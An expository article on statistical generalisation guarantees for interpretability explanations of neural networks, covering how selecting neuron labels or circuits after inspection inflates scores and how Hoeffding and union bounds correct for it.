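# Generalisation guarantees for explanations of AI models chosen after inspecting the model

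## Why an explanation picked after looking can score better than it deserves

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Each neuron in a network turns every input into a number called its activation, and researchers often try to describe in words what makes a given neuron's activation high. They used to write these descriptions by hand. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* set out a method in which GPT-4 both writes the description and scores it. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues wrote descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, for about five cents per neuron.

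Nobody checks half a million labels by eye, so people rely on the score. In current pipelines, according to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), a language model reads the label and then either predicts which tokens (words or parts of words) the neuron or other internal feature fires on, or judges whether marked tokens fit the label.

A generalisation guarantee is a claim that an explanation's score will roughly hold on untried inputs, with a stated chance that the claim is wrong. The simplest guarantee requires people to choose the explanation before they see the inputs used to score it. People often break this condition in interpretability work by choosing an explanation because it scored well.

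The *target model* is the trained network under study, with its weights frozen. An *explanation* is a statement about the target model precise enough to be right or wrong on a given input. For example, the label "fires on pictures of dogs" is an explanation once we set the activation above which the neuron counts as firing, because the label and the neuron then each give a yes or a no for every picture. The *evaluation sample* is the set of inputs on which we compare the two. The label's *observed score* is the share of that sample on which they agree, and its *true score* is the share on which they would agree over the whole population behind the sample. The *generalisation gap* is the observed score minus the true score, but we only ever see the observed score.

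Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that labelling a neuron reverses the usual machine learning task of finding a network that matches human labels. Labelling looks for a human label that matches part of a network, and usually picks the one with the highest agreement on some dataset. A model's score on its training data overstates how well it performs on new data, and the chosen label's score on that dataset is inflated in the same way. In their example, someone traces a chest X-ray model's pneumonia diagnosis to a "lung opacity" neuron that actually responds to markings particular to one hospital.

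### The bound for one explanation

Suppose the evaluation sample consists of n inputs drawn independently from the population, and the label was fixed before anyone drew them. Hoeffding's inequality then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|observed score − true score| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

Yan and colleagues use this margin when they score a label by accuracy. For 200 inputs and δ = 0.05, it is √(3.69/400), or 9.6 percentage points. Four times as many inputs would halve it. The margin does not depend on the size of the target model or the plausibility of the label.

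The proof shows where the condition is needed. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the label is right on input i and 0 if not, and let μ be the true score. By Markov's inequality, for any positive λ, the chance that the average of the Zᵢ exceeds μ by t or more is at most e^(−λnt) times the expected value of e^(λ·Σ(Zᵢ − μ)). The inputs are independent, so this expected value is a product of n factors, one per input. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8) because Zᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and has mean μ. Choosing λ = 4t gives a bound of e^(−2nt²). Doubling this bound to allow for errors in the other direction, then solving for t, gives the formula.

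Both steps of the proof fail if the label depends on the sample. The choice of label then depends partly on the other 199 inputs, so whether the label is right on the first input depends on them too, and the product no longer splits. The mean of each Zᵢ is also no longer the true score of the chosen label.

For any one label, at most one sample in twenty gives a badly misleading score. But different samples give misleading scores for different labels, and a search for the highest score tends to find the labels that the current sample scores misleadingly.

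### A thousand worthless labels

We could test 1,000 labels that have nothing to do with the neuron on the same 200 inputs. We assume that each label is right on any given input with probability one half, and that all errors are independent of one another. A single label will then usually score within four points of 50%, but the best of the thousand will score about 61%.

Suppose a researcher reports only the best-scoring label and uses the margin of error for a single label. They subtract 9.6 points from 61% and claim with 95% confidence that the label's true score is above 51%, when it is 50%. A worthless label needs at least 120 right answers out of 200 for its score minus the margin to exceed 50%. One fixed in advance reaches 120 about three times in a thousand, but with a thousand such labels to choose from, at least one does about 94% of the time.

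*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found regions that seemed to predict human emotions. The paper describes a similar search inside a language model, using 300 sentences from film reviews and a copy of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing about sentiment. It reports the correlation between each main direction of variation in each layer and whether the review was positive. Some of these correlations pass the usual 5% test. The paper deliberately omits a correction for the number of combinations tested, and says the correlations would probably not survive one.

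Real labels are rarely all worthless, and when they aren't, picking the best-scoring one can inflate its score much less. Choi and colleagues generated 25 labels per neuron and kept the one that scored best on a validation set. Each score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 is perfect. For 100 random neurons, they scored the chosen label again on a separate test set. The two scores differed by 0.04 on average. The test score was often slightly lower, and some of the difference may be noise. Choi and colleagues conclude that overfitting to the validation set is not a major problem for their results, though it may slightly raise some absolute scores.

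That seems fair for their case. The effect was mild partly because 25 is a short list. In the example above, the best of 25 worthless labels on 200 inputs would average only 57%. Their candidates also differed a lot in real quality. For one neuron, five sampled labels scored 0.86, 0.28, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01. A label that far ahead would win on almost any sample, so picking it involves little luck. Selection does the most harm when many candidates are about equally good and noise determines which one wins. A guarantee has to cover that situation too, because someone who sees only the winning score can't tell which situation produced it.

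### Inspecting the model and inspecting the sample

Hoeffding's bound still holds if a researcher reads the model's weights before proposing an explanation, as long as the explanation doesn't depend on the evaluation sample. The proof treats the target model and the label as fixed, so chance enters only through the evaluation sample, which must be independent of both. Requiring researchers to propose explanations without opening the model is therefore unnecessary, and would rule out interpretability altogether.

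A researcher might spend a month studying the weights, trace which earlier neurons feed the one in question, reject forty ideas, settle on a label, and only then draw 200 new inputs. The 9.6-point margin would still hold in full, because the new inputs played no part in rejecting the forty ideas. It would also hold if the researcher had studied the neuron's activations on any amount of other data.

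Carlson's *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) builds this separation into a procedure for economists who analyse text. A language model reads texts on which an internal feature is strongly active and writes a description of the feature. The description is then scored on held-out data. Carlson calls this a "firewall" between generating hypotheses and testing them, a term from earlier econometric work.

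Suppose instead that the researcher looks at the neuron's activations on 200 inputs, notices a pattern, and scores the resulting label on the same 200. The bound fails even though the researcher tried only one label and had no list to choose from. An extreme example is the label "fires on exactly the following inputs", followed by the sample inputs on which the neuron fired. It scores 100% on the sample. For every new input it predicts that the neuron won't fire, so it is right only as often as the neuron doesn't fire. Labels in ordinary English cannot copy a sample so completely, but they can still fit chance patterns in it, and longer, more detailed labels can fit more of them.

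Statisticians have long objected to double dipping, which means using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces the objection to Koopmans, who described the practice in 1949, and by 1992 Breiman was calling it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community." *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) gives the example of a clinical trial in which a drug shows no overall effect, but someone finds a subgroup of patients who did well and then uses those patients' results as evidence that the drug works for that subgroup. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) write in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that interpretability has the same weakness. Many findings about the inner workings of networks rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement, which raises the worry that researchers are fitting their interpretations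 to particular inputs.

A less obvious failure can occur even when the label was chosen before the model was trained. Suppose someone scores the label "dogs" on the photographs used to train the network. Training may have pushed the neuron to fire on every dog in those photographs, including unusual-looking ones that it would have missed if it hadn't been trained on them, so the label may score higher than it would on new photographs. Each Zᵢ depends on the other inputs through the weights, and freezing the weights after training does not remove this dependence.

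The evidence for this dependence is indirect. In work on privacy, Maleki and colleagues discuss machine unlearning, the attempt to remove a person's data from a trained model. They note that a model may keep information about the deleted examples even after further training without them. This supports the claim that weights can carry traces of individual training examples, but it doesn't show how much such traces raise an explanation's score.

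The remedy is to score the explanation on inputs that were not in the model's training data, which is easy for a small classifier but harder for a model trained on much of the web. Choi and colleagues drew their texts from public collections of web pages and chats, partly because Llama's training data came from the web, so some overlap is hard to rule out. Comparing validation and test scores could not have revealed any overlap, since it would affect both sets.

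### Choosing from a list and searching adaptively

In the thousand-label example, one could have written down the whole list before drawing any inputs. The *candidate class*, meaning every explanation the search could have returned, is then known and countable, so one can widen the margin to account for its size, as the union bound does. The 25 labels per neuron in Choi and colleagues come close to being fixed in advance in this way. A language model wrote them from one portion of the text, and the researchers ranked them on another, the validation texts. The separation was imperfect because the researchers had trained the label-writing model on labels that ranked highest on the same validation texts for a sample of 2,000 neurons.

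Many searches don't start from a fixed list of candidate explanations. For comparison, the same team had a human expert write labels. The expert could use the automatic scorer and keep rewriting until the validation score went up, and tried about three labels per neuron. Software agents now work in a similar way. MAIA, an agent for explaining image models, can propose inputs, examine the activations and design new experiments from the results, as Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* explains. The agent in *Automating interpretability with agents* gathers evidence on a feature, forms a hypothesis, tests it on examples that should and should not activate the feature, then scores and refines the explanation.

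In *adaptive choice*, results on the evaluation sample guide the next attempt, so the number of attempts no longer measures how much selection took place. The expert's second label depended on how the first one scored, and a different sample would have led to a different second label. The candidate class includes every label the search might have reached this way, most of which were never written down. Three attempts can therefore involve far more than three candidates, and over many rounds the score can be inflated more than it would be by choosing from a fixed list of the same length. The bound still applies to the final label if its score comes from inputs that weren't used in the search. Choi and colleagues took this precaution when they compared the expert with the machine. They picked each side's best label on the validation set and reported its score on the test set, which was 0.55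 for the expert and 0.61 for the machine.

If the evaluation sample guided the choice of explanation, one can widen the bound to cover the whole class of candidates or correct for the particular selection that took place. Alternatively, one can score the chosen explanation on data kept back for a single test, draw new inputs during the search, or strictly limit what the search learns from data it reuses. For some target models and explanations, one can also prove the claim for every input, which leaves no sampling error to bound.

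## Stating the explanation as a claim that can be scored

All of these methods need a precise claim, and most of them bound an average, so we first have to specify what we are averaging and over what. The claim has five parts: the population of inputs, the population of interventions (changes we make inside the network during the test, if any), a score between 0 and 1 for each test, a threshold for the average score, and a baseline to compare that average with. Changing any of the first three changes the true score. We use the threshold and the baseline to judge whether that score is good.

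*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes every such test with three ingredients: a distribution μ over queries, a set E of admissible explanations, and a discrepancy measure D. A query is any well-defined question about the network, such as what it would output on a certain prompt if we forced one activation to a certain value. The network gives one answer to the query and the explanation predicts another, and D measures how far apart they are. The risk of an explanation e is then

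L(e) = the average, over queries q drawn from μ, of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

If D always lies between 0 and 1, then 1 − L(e) is the true score. The set E is the candidate class. It doesn't affect the risk of any one explanation, but if even the lowest risk in E is high, no explanation in E fits the network well, and searching E for longer won't help.

No choice of the three is right for every purpose, and a researcher could pick one that makes a favourite explanation look good. The paper therefore proposes that researchers report their choice, so that readers can see, for instance, that E was a short list, and treat that as an assumption.

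### A neuron label

For the label "fires on pictures of dogs", each query is a picture, and the test involves no intervention. The activation cutoff determines whether the neuron counts as firing on a picture, but a judge, either a person or a language model, has to look at the picture and decide whether the label applies.

The judge is part of the claim, because the same label has two true scores if one judge counts wolves and cartoon dogs as dogs and another doesn't. The claim should name the judge, including the model version and prompt or the instructions to human raters, and nobody should change these after seeing scores. Trying five judges and keeping the most favourable one is selection, just like trying five labels. A judge that sometimes gives different answers for the same picture isn't a problem if we take a fresh reading for each picture, since the true score is then an average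 over pictures and readings.

The population and the baseline matter just as much. Suppose a neuron fires on 2% of pictures, so the label "never fires" is right 98% of the time. If the label "dogs" applies to half of the pictures on which the neuron fires and to 1% of the rest, it is right 98.02% of the time, which is almost no better than "never fires". If we draw half the pictures from those on which the neuron fires, "dogs" scores 74.5% and "never fires" scores 50%. The second population shows much more clearly that the label has captured something, though it no longer reflects how often the neuron fires in ordinary use.

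Some popular scores don't fit this form. For example, the correlation that Choi and colleagues used for their neuron labels is not an average of per-input scores, so Hoeffding's bound doesn't apply to it directly.

### A simplified model

Other explanations are claims about what would happen if we changed something inside the network. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, sorts these into two kinds of estimand, a population quantity that we estimate from a sample. The first, fidelity, is how closely a simpler model matches the original when we make corresponding changes inside both. The second, recovery, is how much of a behaviour returns when we restore chosen components. Geiger (2025) places tests of both kinds within causal abstraction, a theory of how a simple causal model can represent a more detailed one.

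Asiaee measured fidelity on a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its second hidden layer has 512 units. One simplified model kept only the 256 units whose activations varied most across the training images. Each test was an interchange intervention:

1. Draw two images, a source and a donor.
2. Select each of the 256 retained units independently with probability p.
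3. Run both networks on the source image, but give the selected units the values they take on the donor image.
4. Check whether the two networks name the same digit.

Fidelity is the share of tests in which the simplified model and the original network give the same answer. The simplified model's estimated fidelity was 0.990 with p = 0.1 and 0.689 with p = 0.5. The network, the simplified model and the images were the same, so the drop came entirely from changing the population of interventions. This is probably because at p = 0.5 about half the retained units carry one image and half carry the other. The simplified model's output is then close to the boundary between two answers, and the original network's 256 extra units can move its output across that boundary.

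Neither value of p is the correct one. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention populations, from mild to severe. Reporting a baseline also helps, because a model that kept 256 randomly chosen units scored 0.954 at p = 0.1. Passing 0.95 alone therefore doesn't show that a simplified model is better than random pruning.

The choice of discrepancy measure can also affect whether an explanation is accepted. In a separate test at p = 0.5, Asiaee obtained a fidelity of 0.674 when measuring whether the two networks predicted the same digit, and 0.578 when using a clipped KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the networks assign to all ten digits. The intervals around these estimates did not overlap, so a threshold of 0.625 would accept the explanation under only the first measure. At p = 0.2 and below, the intervals overlapped.

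### A circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. The most studied one is in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and concerns a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Ann and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to", the model should continue with "Ann". The model gives every possible next word a number called a logit, which is higher for more likely words. The behaviour score g is the logit of the right name, "Ann", minus that of the wrong one, "Tom".

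To test a circuit by patching, we run the model on this clean prompt and on a corrupted prompt with other names. We then run the corrupted prompt again, this time copying in the activations that the circuit's components had on the clean prompt. Asiaee defines the normalised recovery as

Δ = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted), clipped to the range 0 to 1.

If g is 4 on the clean prompt, 0 on the corrupted one and 3 after patching, the recovery is 0.75. Clipping sets recovery values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

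Hoeffding's bound requires this fixed range. Without it, a single prompt whose denominator is close to zero can dominate the average. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) used a similar ratio without clipping in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

Clipping changes the quantity we are estimating. If two prompts have raw recoveries of 1.6 and 0.4, clipping lowers their average from 1.0 to 0.7. If the recoveries are −0.6 and 1.0, it raises the average from 0.2 to 0.5. Clipping also gives the maximum score of 1 to a circuit that triples the clean score. Asiaee considers this often acceptable, since extreme values can come from interventions that put the network in states it doesn't normally reach. Anyone who counts overshooting as a failure can instead score each prompt by 1 − |r − 1|, where r is the raw recovery,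 and set negative results to 0.

The score also depends on the order of averaging. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) divides one average over all prompts by another, while Asiaee computes a ratio for each prompt and then averages the ratios. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 10 and 1, and the circuit's are 8 and 1.5. Dividing the averages gives 86%, but averaging the ratios gives 115%. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher percentages for the IOI circuit when they averaged the ratios. Hoeffding's bound applies directly only to an average of per-prompt scores with a fixed range.

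Asiaee estimated recovery for IOI circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads, the components that move information between words. All the estimates fell between 0.959 and 0.972, so a recovery threshold of 0.90 can't distinguish a three-head circuit from a thirteen-head one. This may be because patching clean activations into a corrupted run is a lenient test. Miller and colleagues point out that the clean signal can then continue through connections outside the circuit. A stricter test runs the clean prompt and replaces everything outside the circuit, so information specific to that prompt can flow only through the circuit.

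### What to put in place of the missing parts

That stricter test ablates the activations outside the circuit, meaning it replaces them with other values. Researchers may use zeros, the average activation over many prompts, or the activation from another prompt, which they call resampling.

The original IOI study replaced activations outside its circuit with averages and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit in other reasonable ways and found that using resampled activations instead of averages gave lower scores. Replacing individual connections rather than whole components raised the median score to well over 100%. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%, which would have left the original researchers much less confident in their circuit.

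A tiny network with a known program shows why the choice of ablation method matters. One of its connections carries useful information only about the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling the connection preserves this information, so the circuit can leave the connection out, but setting it to zero destroys the information, so the circuit must include it. Miller and colleagues conclude that no circuit is best for a set of prompts until someone also specifies the ablation method and the metric. For IOI, they suggest replacing activations with zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that determines that a name comes next, and with averages if it should only choose between the names.

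The problem also affects comparisons between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits and measured how often the standard score was better for the circuit that performed worse on new prompts. In a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year, this happened for 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zeros. When the score was wrong under zeros, the circuit it favoured was about 26 percentage points less accurate on average. Zeros weren't always the worst choice. In comparisons of the published IOI circuit with altered versions, the score was wrong for 33.9% of pairs under averages and 3.9% under zeros. The accuracy test itself used resampling, so these figures are better evidence that the methods disagree than that resampling is right.

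Some conclusions hold when the method changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed circuits from five language models by setting their activations to zero, then repeated the experiments using average activations instead and reached the same conclusions.

### Baselines

Removing any set of components damages a network to some extent, so Li and Subramani compared removing each circuit with removing a random set of components of the same size and type. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage. They then made a stricter comparison, with the circuits for other tasks. For circuits made of attention heads and whole layer blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. With a different method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. These circuits mattered to the tasks but were barely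 specific to them, which the comparison with random components could not have shown.

Random sets of connections can also be too easy to beat. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same size, and every circuit ranks at the top. An alternative is to run the whole method on copies of the network with random weights, to test whether it would find an explanation there too. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 20 such copies are enough for a test at the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21.

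A threshold has no such reference point, and setting it very high may rule out most circuits. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) estimates that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

### Deriving the interventions from the hypothesis

A list of attention heads does not show what each head computes. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* described a way to test more detailed hypotheses, using interventions determined by the hypothesis. The researcher draws a diagram of the supposed computation and matches each step to a part of the network.

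Suppose a network takes three numbers, and the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and part D combines the two checks. If this is right, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since the first number exceeds 3 in both. If a part is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its activation should be replaceable with its activation on any other input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these permitted swaps as possible at once, choosing the replacements at random, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

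Redwood Research tried this on a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. On their scale, 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled. Two partial versions of the hypothesis scored 88% and 84%, and the version that combined them scored 72%. More detailed hypotheses permit more swaps, so their errors are easier to detect. For a network that continues repeated text, a first hypothesis scored 35% and a revised one scored 86%.

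A bound on such a score must specify the population it covers. One run of the combined parenthesis hypothesis uses up to 51 different inputs. If every run draws them from one fixed dataset, extra runs only make the estimate of the score for that dataset more precise. To bound the score for the wider population, we need fresh inputs for each run.

A false hypothesis can still pass. If two features always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't show which one the network uses. The scores are also hard to interpret. One of the researchers wrote in a comment under the post that they had thought they understood the scores but were in fact confused about them. In a review, also in the comments, the team suggests that few people adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad, and that this judgement is fair.

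### What an average allows

All these scores are averages, so an explanation can score highly and still fail completely on some inputs. An average recovery of 0.90 can mean full recovery on nine prompts in ten and none on the tenth. If a kind of prompt makes up 2% of the population, a label or circuit can fail on every prompt of that kind and still score 0.98. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matched the full model fairly well on average but not on many individual prompts. The circuit also did systematically better with one order of the two names than with the other.

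It can help to score each prompt 1 if its recovery is at least 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The average is then the share of prompts on which the circuit works that well, so a bound on the average is a bound on that share. If a particular group of inputs matters, we can treat it as a separate population and draw a sample from it. We will still miss failures too rare to appear in a sample. For example, a failure that affects one prompt in a thousand has about an 82% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200 prompts.

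### A claim to copy

The claim below is about a three-head IOI circuit. Its threshold, required lead over the baseline and sample size are illustrative, and anyone using the claim should set these values before drawing the sample.

| Item | What the claim states |
|---|---|
| Target model | GPT-2 Small, with its published weights |
| Explanation | Attention heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, counting from zero) are enough to restore the model's preference for the right name |
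| Inputs | One of 15 saved sentence templates, one of two name orders, and two different names from a saved list of 100, all drawn uniformly: 297,000 possible prompts, and no claim about other sentences |
| Interventions | For each prompt, draw a corrupted prompt with the same template and three new names from the list; run it with the three heads' clean activations copied in at every word position |
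| Score | Normalised recovery of the logit difference, clipped to 0–1; 0 if the clean difference is not larger than the corrupted one |
| Threshold | The average score over the population is at least 0.90 |
| Baseline | That average is at least 0.20 higher than the average for three other heads, two from layer 9 and one from layer 10, drawn afresh for each prompt |
| Test | 2,000 independent prompts, drawn after fixing every line above. Assert the claim only if the observed average is at least 0.934 and the observed lead over the baseline is at least 0.267 |
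| Chance of error | At most 5%: 2.5% for the threshold and 2.5% for the baseline. Hoeffding's margin is 0.033 for the average and twice that for the lead, which can range from −1 to 1 |

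## Bounding every explanation that could have been chosen

The three-head claim relies on Hoeffding's bound for a single explanation, which doesn't cover the winner of a search over the same prompts. We can get a valid margin by requiring the observed scores of all candidates to be close to their true scores simultaneously. This covers the winner because it is one of the candidates.

The *union bound* makes this possible. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. Suppose the candidate class contains k explanations, and each has a misleading score with probability at most δ/k. The chance that any of them does is then at most k × δ/k = δ. Replacing δ with δ/k in Hoeffding's bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all k explanations at once,

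|observed score − true score| ≤ √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n ).

For the thousand worthless labels tested on 200 inputs, the margin grows from 9.6 points to 16.3. The best label scored 61%, so we can conclude only that its true score is at least 44%, which is correct.

The margin grows slowly with k because k appears only inside a logarithm. With 1,000 candidates, doubling the list requires only about 7% more inputs for the same margin. The candidates needn't be independent of one another. The search can also be adaptive, with any number of retries after seeing every score, provided it always returns a member of the class.

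But k has to include every explanation the search could have returned. If a researcher looks at the neuron's activations on the evaluation sample, cuts a list of 20,000 words down to 50 and then scores those 50, k is still 20,000.

### Neuron labels from a fixed list

Yan and colleagues apply this argument to neuron labels. Their Theorem 3.1 covers any measure of similarity between a label and a neuron that has a known error margin r(δ), meaning that the estimate for one fixed label is off by more than r(δ) with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all k labels on a list are then within r(δ/k) of their true values. They assume a finite list and images drawn independently from the population. On their project page, they also require the measure to lie between 0 and 1.

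With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin for accuracy is √(10.6/20,000), or 2.3 percentage points. A single label fixed in advance would have a margin of 1.4 points. One of the lists that Yan and colleagues use has 20,000 English words, which would raise the margin to 2.6 points.

The same method can cover many neurons at once. Choi and colleagues have 25 labels per neuron, or about 11.5 million in total. If we scored that many labels by accuracy on 10,000 new inputs, all the scores would be within 3.2 percentage points of the true accuracies, with 95% confidence.

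A corollary is that the chosen label's true score is at most 2r below the highest true score on the list, where r is the common margin. In the example, 2r is 4.6 points. The chosen label's true score is at least its observed score minus r. Its observed score is at least as high as that of the truly best label, because it was chosen for having the highest observed score. The best label's observed score is at least its true score minus r. If every label on the list is poor, the chosen one will be poor too.

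When the inputs are text, tokens from the same document tend to resemble one another, so 10,000 tokens taken from 100 documents are not 10,000 independent draws. A safe approach is to average the score within each document and set n to 100. With 1,000 labels, this gives a margin of 23 points.

Hoeffding's interval is wider than necessary for yes-or-no scores far from 50%, because it allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs when the true score is 50%. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a narrower interval based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This interval contains every possible true score μ for which n × KL(observed score, μ) is at most ln(2k/δ). If a label from the list of 1,000 scores 95% on 10,000 images, Hoeffding's interval runs from 92.7% to 97.3%,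 while the KL interval runs from about 93.9% to 95.9%.

### Rare concepts and other measures

Accuracy is often a poor measure for neurons that rarely fire, so researchers use several others. The most common alternative for ranking is AUROC, the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on a random picture that shows the concept than on a random picture that doesn't. A neuron unrelated to the concept scores 0.5.

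Yan and colleagues derive margins for five measures, all of the form √( ln(2k/δ) / 2m ), where m is an effective number of images that depends on the measure. The table gives m for a sample of 10,000 images in which the concept appears in 0.1% of the images and the neuron fires on 5%. The margins assume a list of 1,000 concepts and δ = 0.05.

| Measure | What it measures | Effective images, m | Margin |
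|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all images on which label and neuron agree | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| AUROC | How well the activation ranks images with the concept above those without it | 10 | 0.73 |
| Recall | Share of images with the concept on which the neuron fires | 10 | 0.73 |
| Precision | Share of images on which the neuron fires that show the concept | 500 | 0.10 |
| IoU (intersection over union) | Images with both, as a share of images with either | about 500 | 0.10 |

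For AUROC, m is nρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of images that show the concept. A margin of 0.73 is too wide to be useful, because even a perfect observed AUROC of 1 would show only that the true value is at least 0.27, which is below the 0.5 an unrelated neuron would score.

Accuracy has the smallest margin, but a rare concept's label scores barely higher on it than a label that never applies. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, the two would score 95.08% and 95%.

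If the measure must be AUROC, we can sample images with the concept and images without it separately. AUROC compares these two groups, so its true value doesn't depend on how common the concept is. With 5,000 random images of each kind, the margin falls to 4.6 points. However, each concept then needs its own sample, and finding 5,000 images of a concept that appears in one image in a thousand means searching about five million.

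For measures other than accuracy, the margin can also differ between labels on the same list. The chosen label can then fall short of the best by up to the sum of their two margins, rather than 2r. Picking the highest observed score favours rare concepts, whose scores are noisiest. We can instead pick the label with the highest lower limit (observed score minus its own margin). This is valid because all the limits hold at once.

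Yan and colleagues check these rates on simulated data with known true scores. They draw 1,000 datasets of each size and record the error that 95% of the datasets stay below. For a concept present in 5% of images, accuracy has the smallest error, AUROC comes next, and the other three are similar. For a concept present in 0.1%, the errors for AUROC and recall are much larger than those for precision and IoU, which is consistent with the table.

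In another simulation, they generate 1,000 concepts with frequencies between 0.01% and 10%, pick the one with the highest observed similarity, and measure how far its true similarity falls short of the best. The shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. These results support the algebra, but the simulated images are independent by construction, so the simulation can't show whether the images in a real collection are independent.

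Some scores have no such formula, including the correlation that Choi and colleagues used. Yan and colleagues find that the correlation's error also shrinks at roughly 1/√n, both in simulations and on ImageNet photographs. This finding is useful for planning a study, but it isn't a guarantee.

### Counting circuits

Circuits are easy to count because they are subsets of a known set of components. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so there are 487,344 possible three-head circuits. If someone had picked the three heads in the claim above by trying them on the same 2,000 prompts, the margin would double from 3.3 to 6.6 points at the same 2.5% chance of error, so the observed recovery would have to reach 0.967 instead of 0.934.

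There are about 770 trillion ways to choose 10 of the 144 heads. With 2,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(38.0/4,000), or 9.7 points. If the circuit can be any subset of the heads, of any size, there are 2¹⁴⁴ candidates and the margin is 16.1 points. These margins are the same whether the search tries ten circuits or ten million.

The count can also include choices about the test. If the search also picks among three ablation methods and two ways of computing the score, there are six times as many candidates, but the margin for 10-head circuits rises only from 9.7 to 10.0 points. That seems a small increase for protection against the flexibility that Miller and colleagues found in circuit scores, although each score must still lie between 0 and 1.

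Counting works much worse for finer-grained circuits. Suppose a network has 30,000 connections and the search can return any 1,000 of them. The logarithm of the number of candidates is about 4,380, so with 2,000 prompts the margin exceeds 100 points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 220,000 prompts.

The union bound is often pessimistic when the possible explanations are similar. Two circuits that differ in one unimportant connection get nearly the same score on any sample, but the bound counts them as two separate chances to be misled. The same is true of labels such as "dog" and "puppy". Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their bound ignores relations between concepts and could be tighter for particular lists of concepts.

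### Labels that nobody listed

The main objection is that many labels don't come from a list, because a person or a language model invents them after looking at the neuron's activations. Yan and colleagues say that most existing methods meet their assumptions, and their examples choose from finite lists. But their project page also mentions methods in which a language model names neurons by summarising. Those methods have no list of 1,000 concepts fixed in advance, and k can't be just the number of labels the model happened to write.

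We can fix the vocabulary and a maximum length of B tokens instead of fixing the list of labels. Every label the search could produce is then one of a large but finite number of strings, and we know that number before drawing any inputs.

Bertran, Roth and Wu prove a bound of this kind. They study AI agents that tune machine-learning models and pass on the winning recipe as a short message. Their Theorem 1, which they credit to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues, requires a finite set of messages and a decoder, a fixed rule that turns each message into something we can score. Both must be chosen before anyone sees the evaluation data. Each message's decoded result is then fixed in advance, so Hoeffding's bound applies to it, and a union bound covers the whole set.

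Their Corollary 2 counts the messages. There are |V|ᵇ strings of exactly b tokens from a vocabulary of |V| tokens. Adding these up for every length from 0 to B gives at most |V|^(B+1). With probability at least 1 − δ, the margin for every message is therefore at most

√( ( (B + 1) ln|V| + ln(2/δ) ) / 2n ).

For labels of up to 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, with δ = 0.05, the numerator is 33 × 10.8 + 3.7, or about 361. The margin is 19 points with 5,000 inputs and 6 points with 50,000. A label that scores 90% on 5,000 inputs therefore has a true score of at least 71%, even if a language model wrote it while looking at those inputs. Limiting labels to 10 tokens would reduce the margin for 5,000 inputs to 11 points.

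The length limit works because listing exactly the inputs on which the neuron fired would take far more than 32 tokens. If the neuron fired on 100 of the 5,000 inputs, there are many more possible sets of 100 inputs than 32-token labels, so most of those sets have no label that picks them out.

Bertran and colleagues study research agents and don't test neuron labels, so applying their result to explanations is an inference. But the proof doesn't depend on what the messages describe. In our case the message is the label, and the decoder is the judge who reads it and predicts whether the neuron will fire on each input. The count includes even nonsense strings, because the judge makes predictions from them too, which gives them a true score.

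Because the judge must be fixed, the bound covers the judge's reading of the written label, not what the researcher meant by it. Similarly, in the agents' case, it covers the model that a fresh agent builds from the message, not the original agent's model. Suppose a researcher writes "formal language" after seeing the activations, then scores the label by hand. They may count a borderline sentence as formal because they remember that the neuron fired on it. Their memory of the sample then affects the score in a way the label doesn't capture, and counting labels can't account for that.

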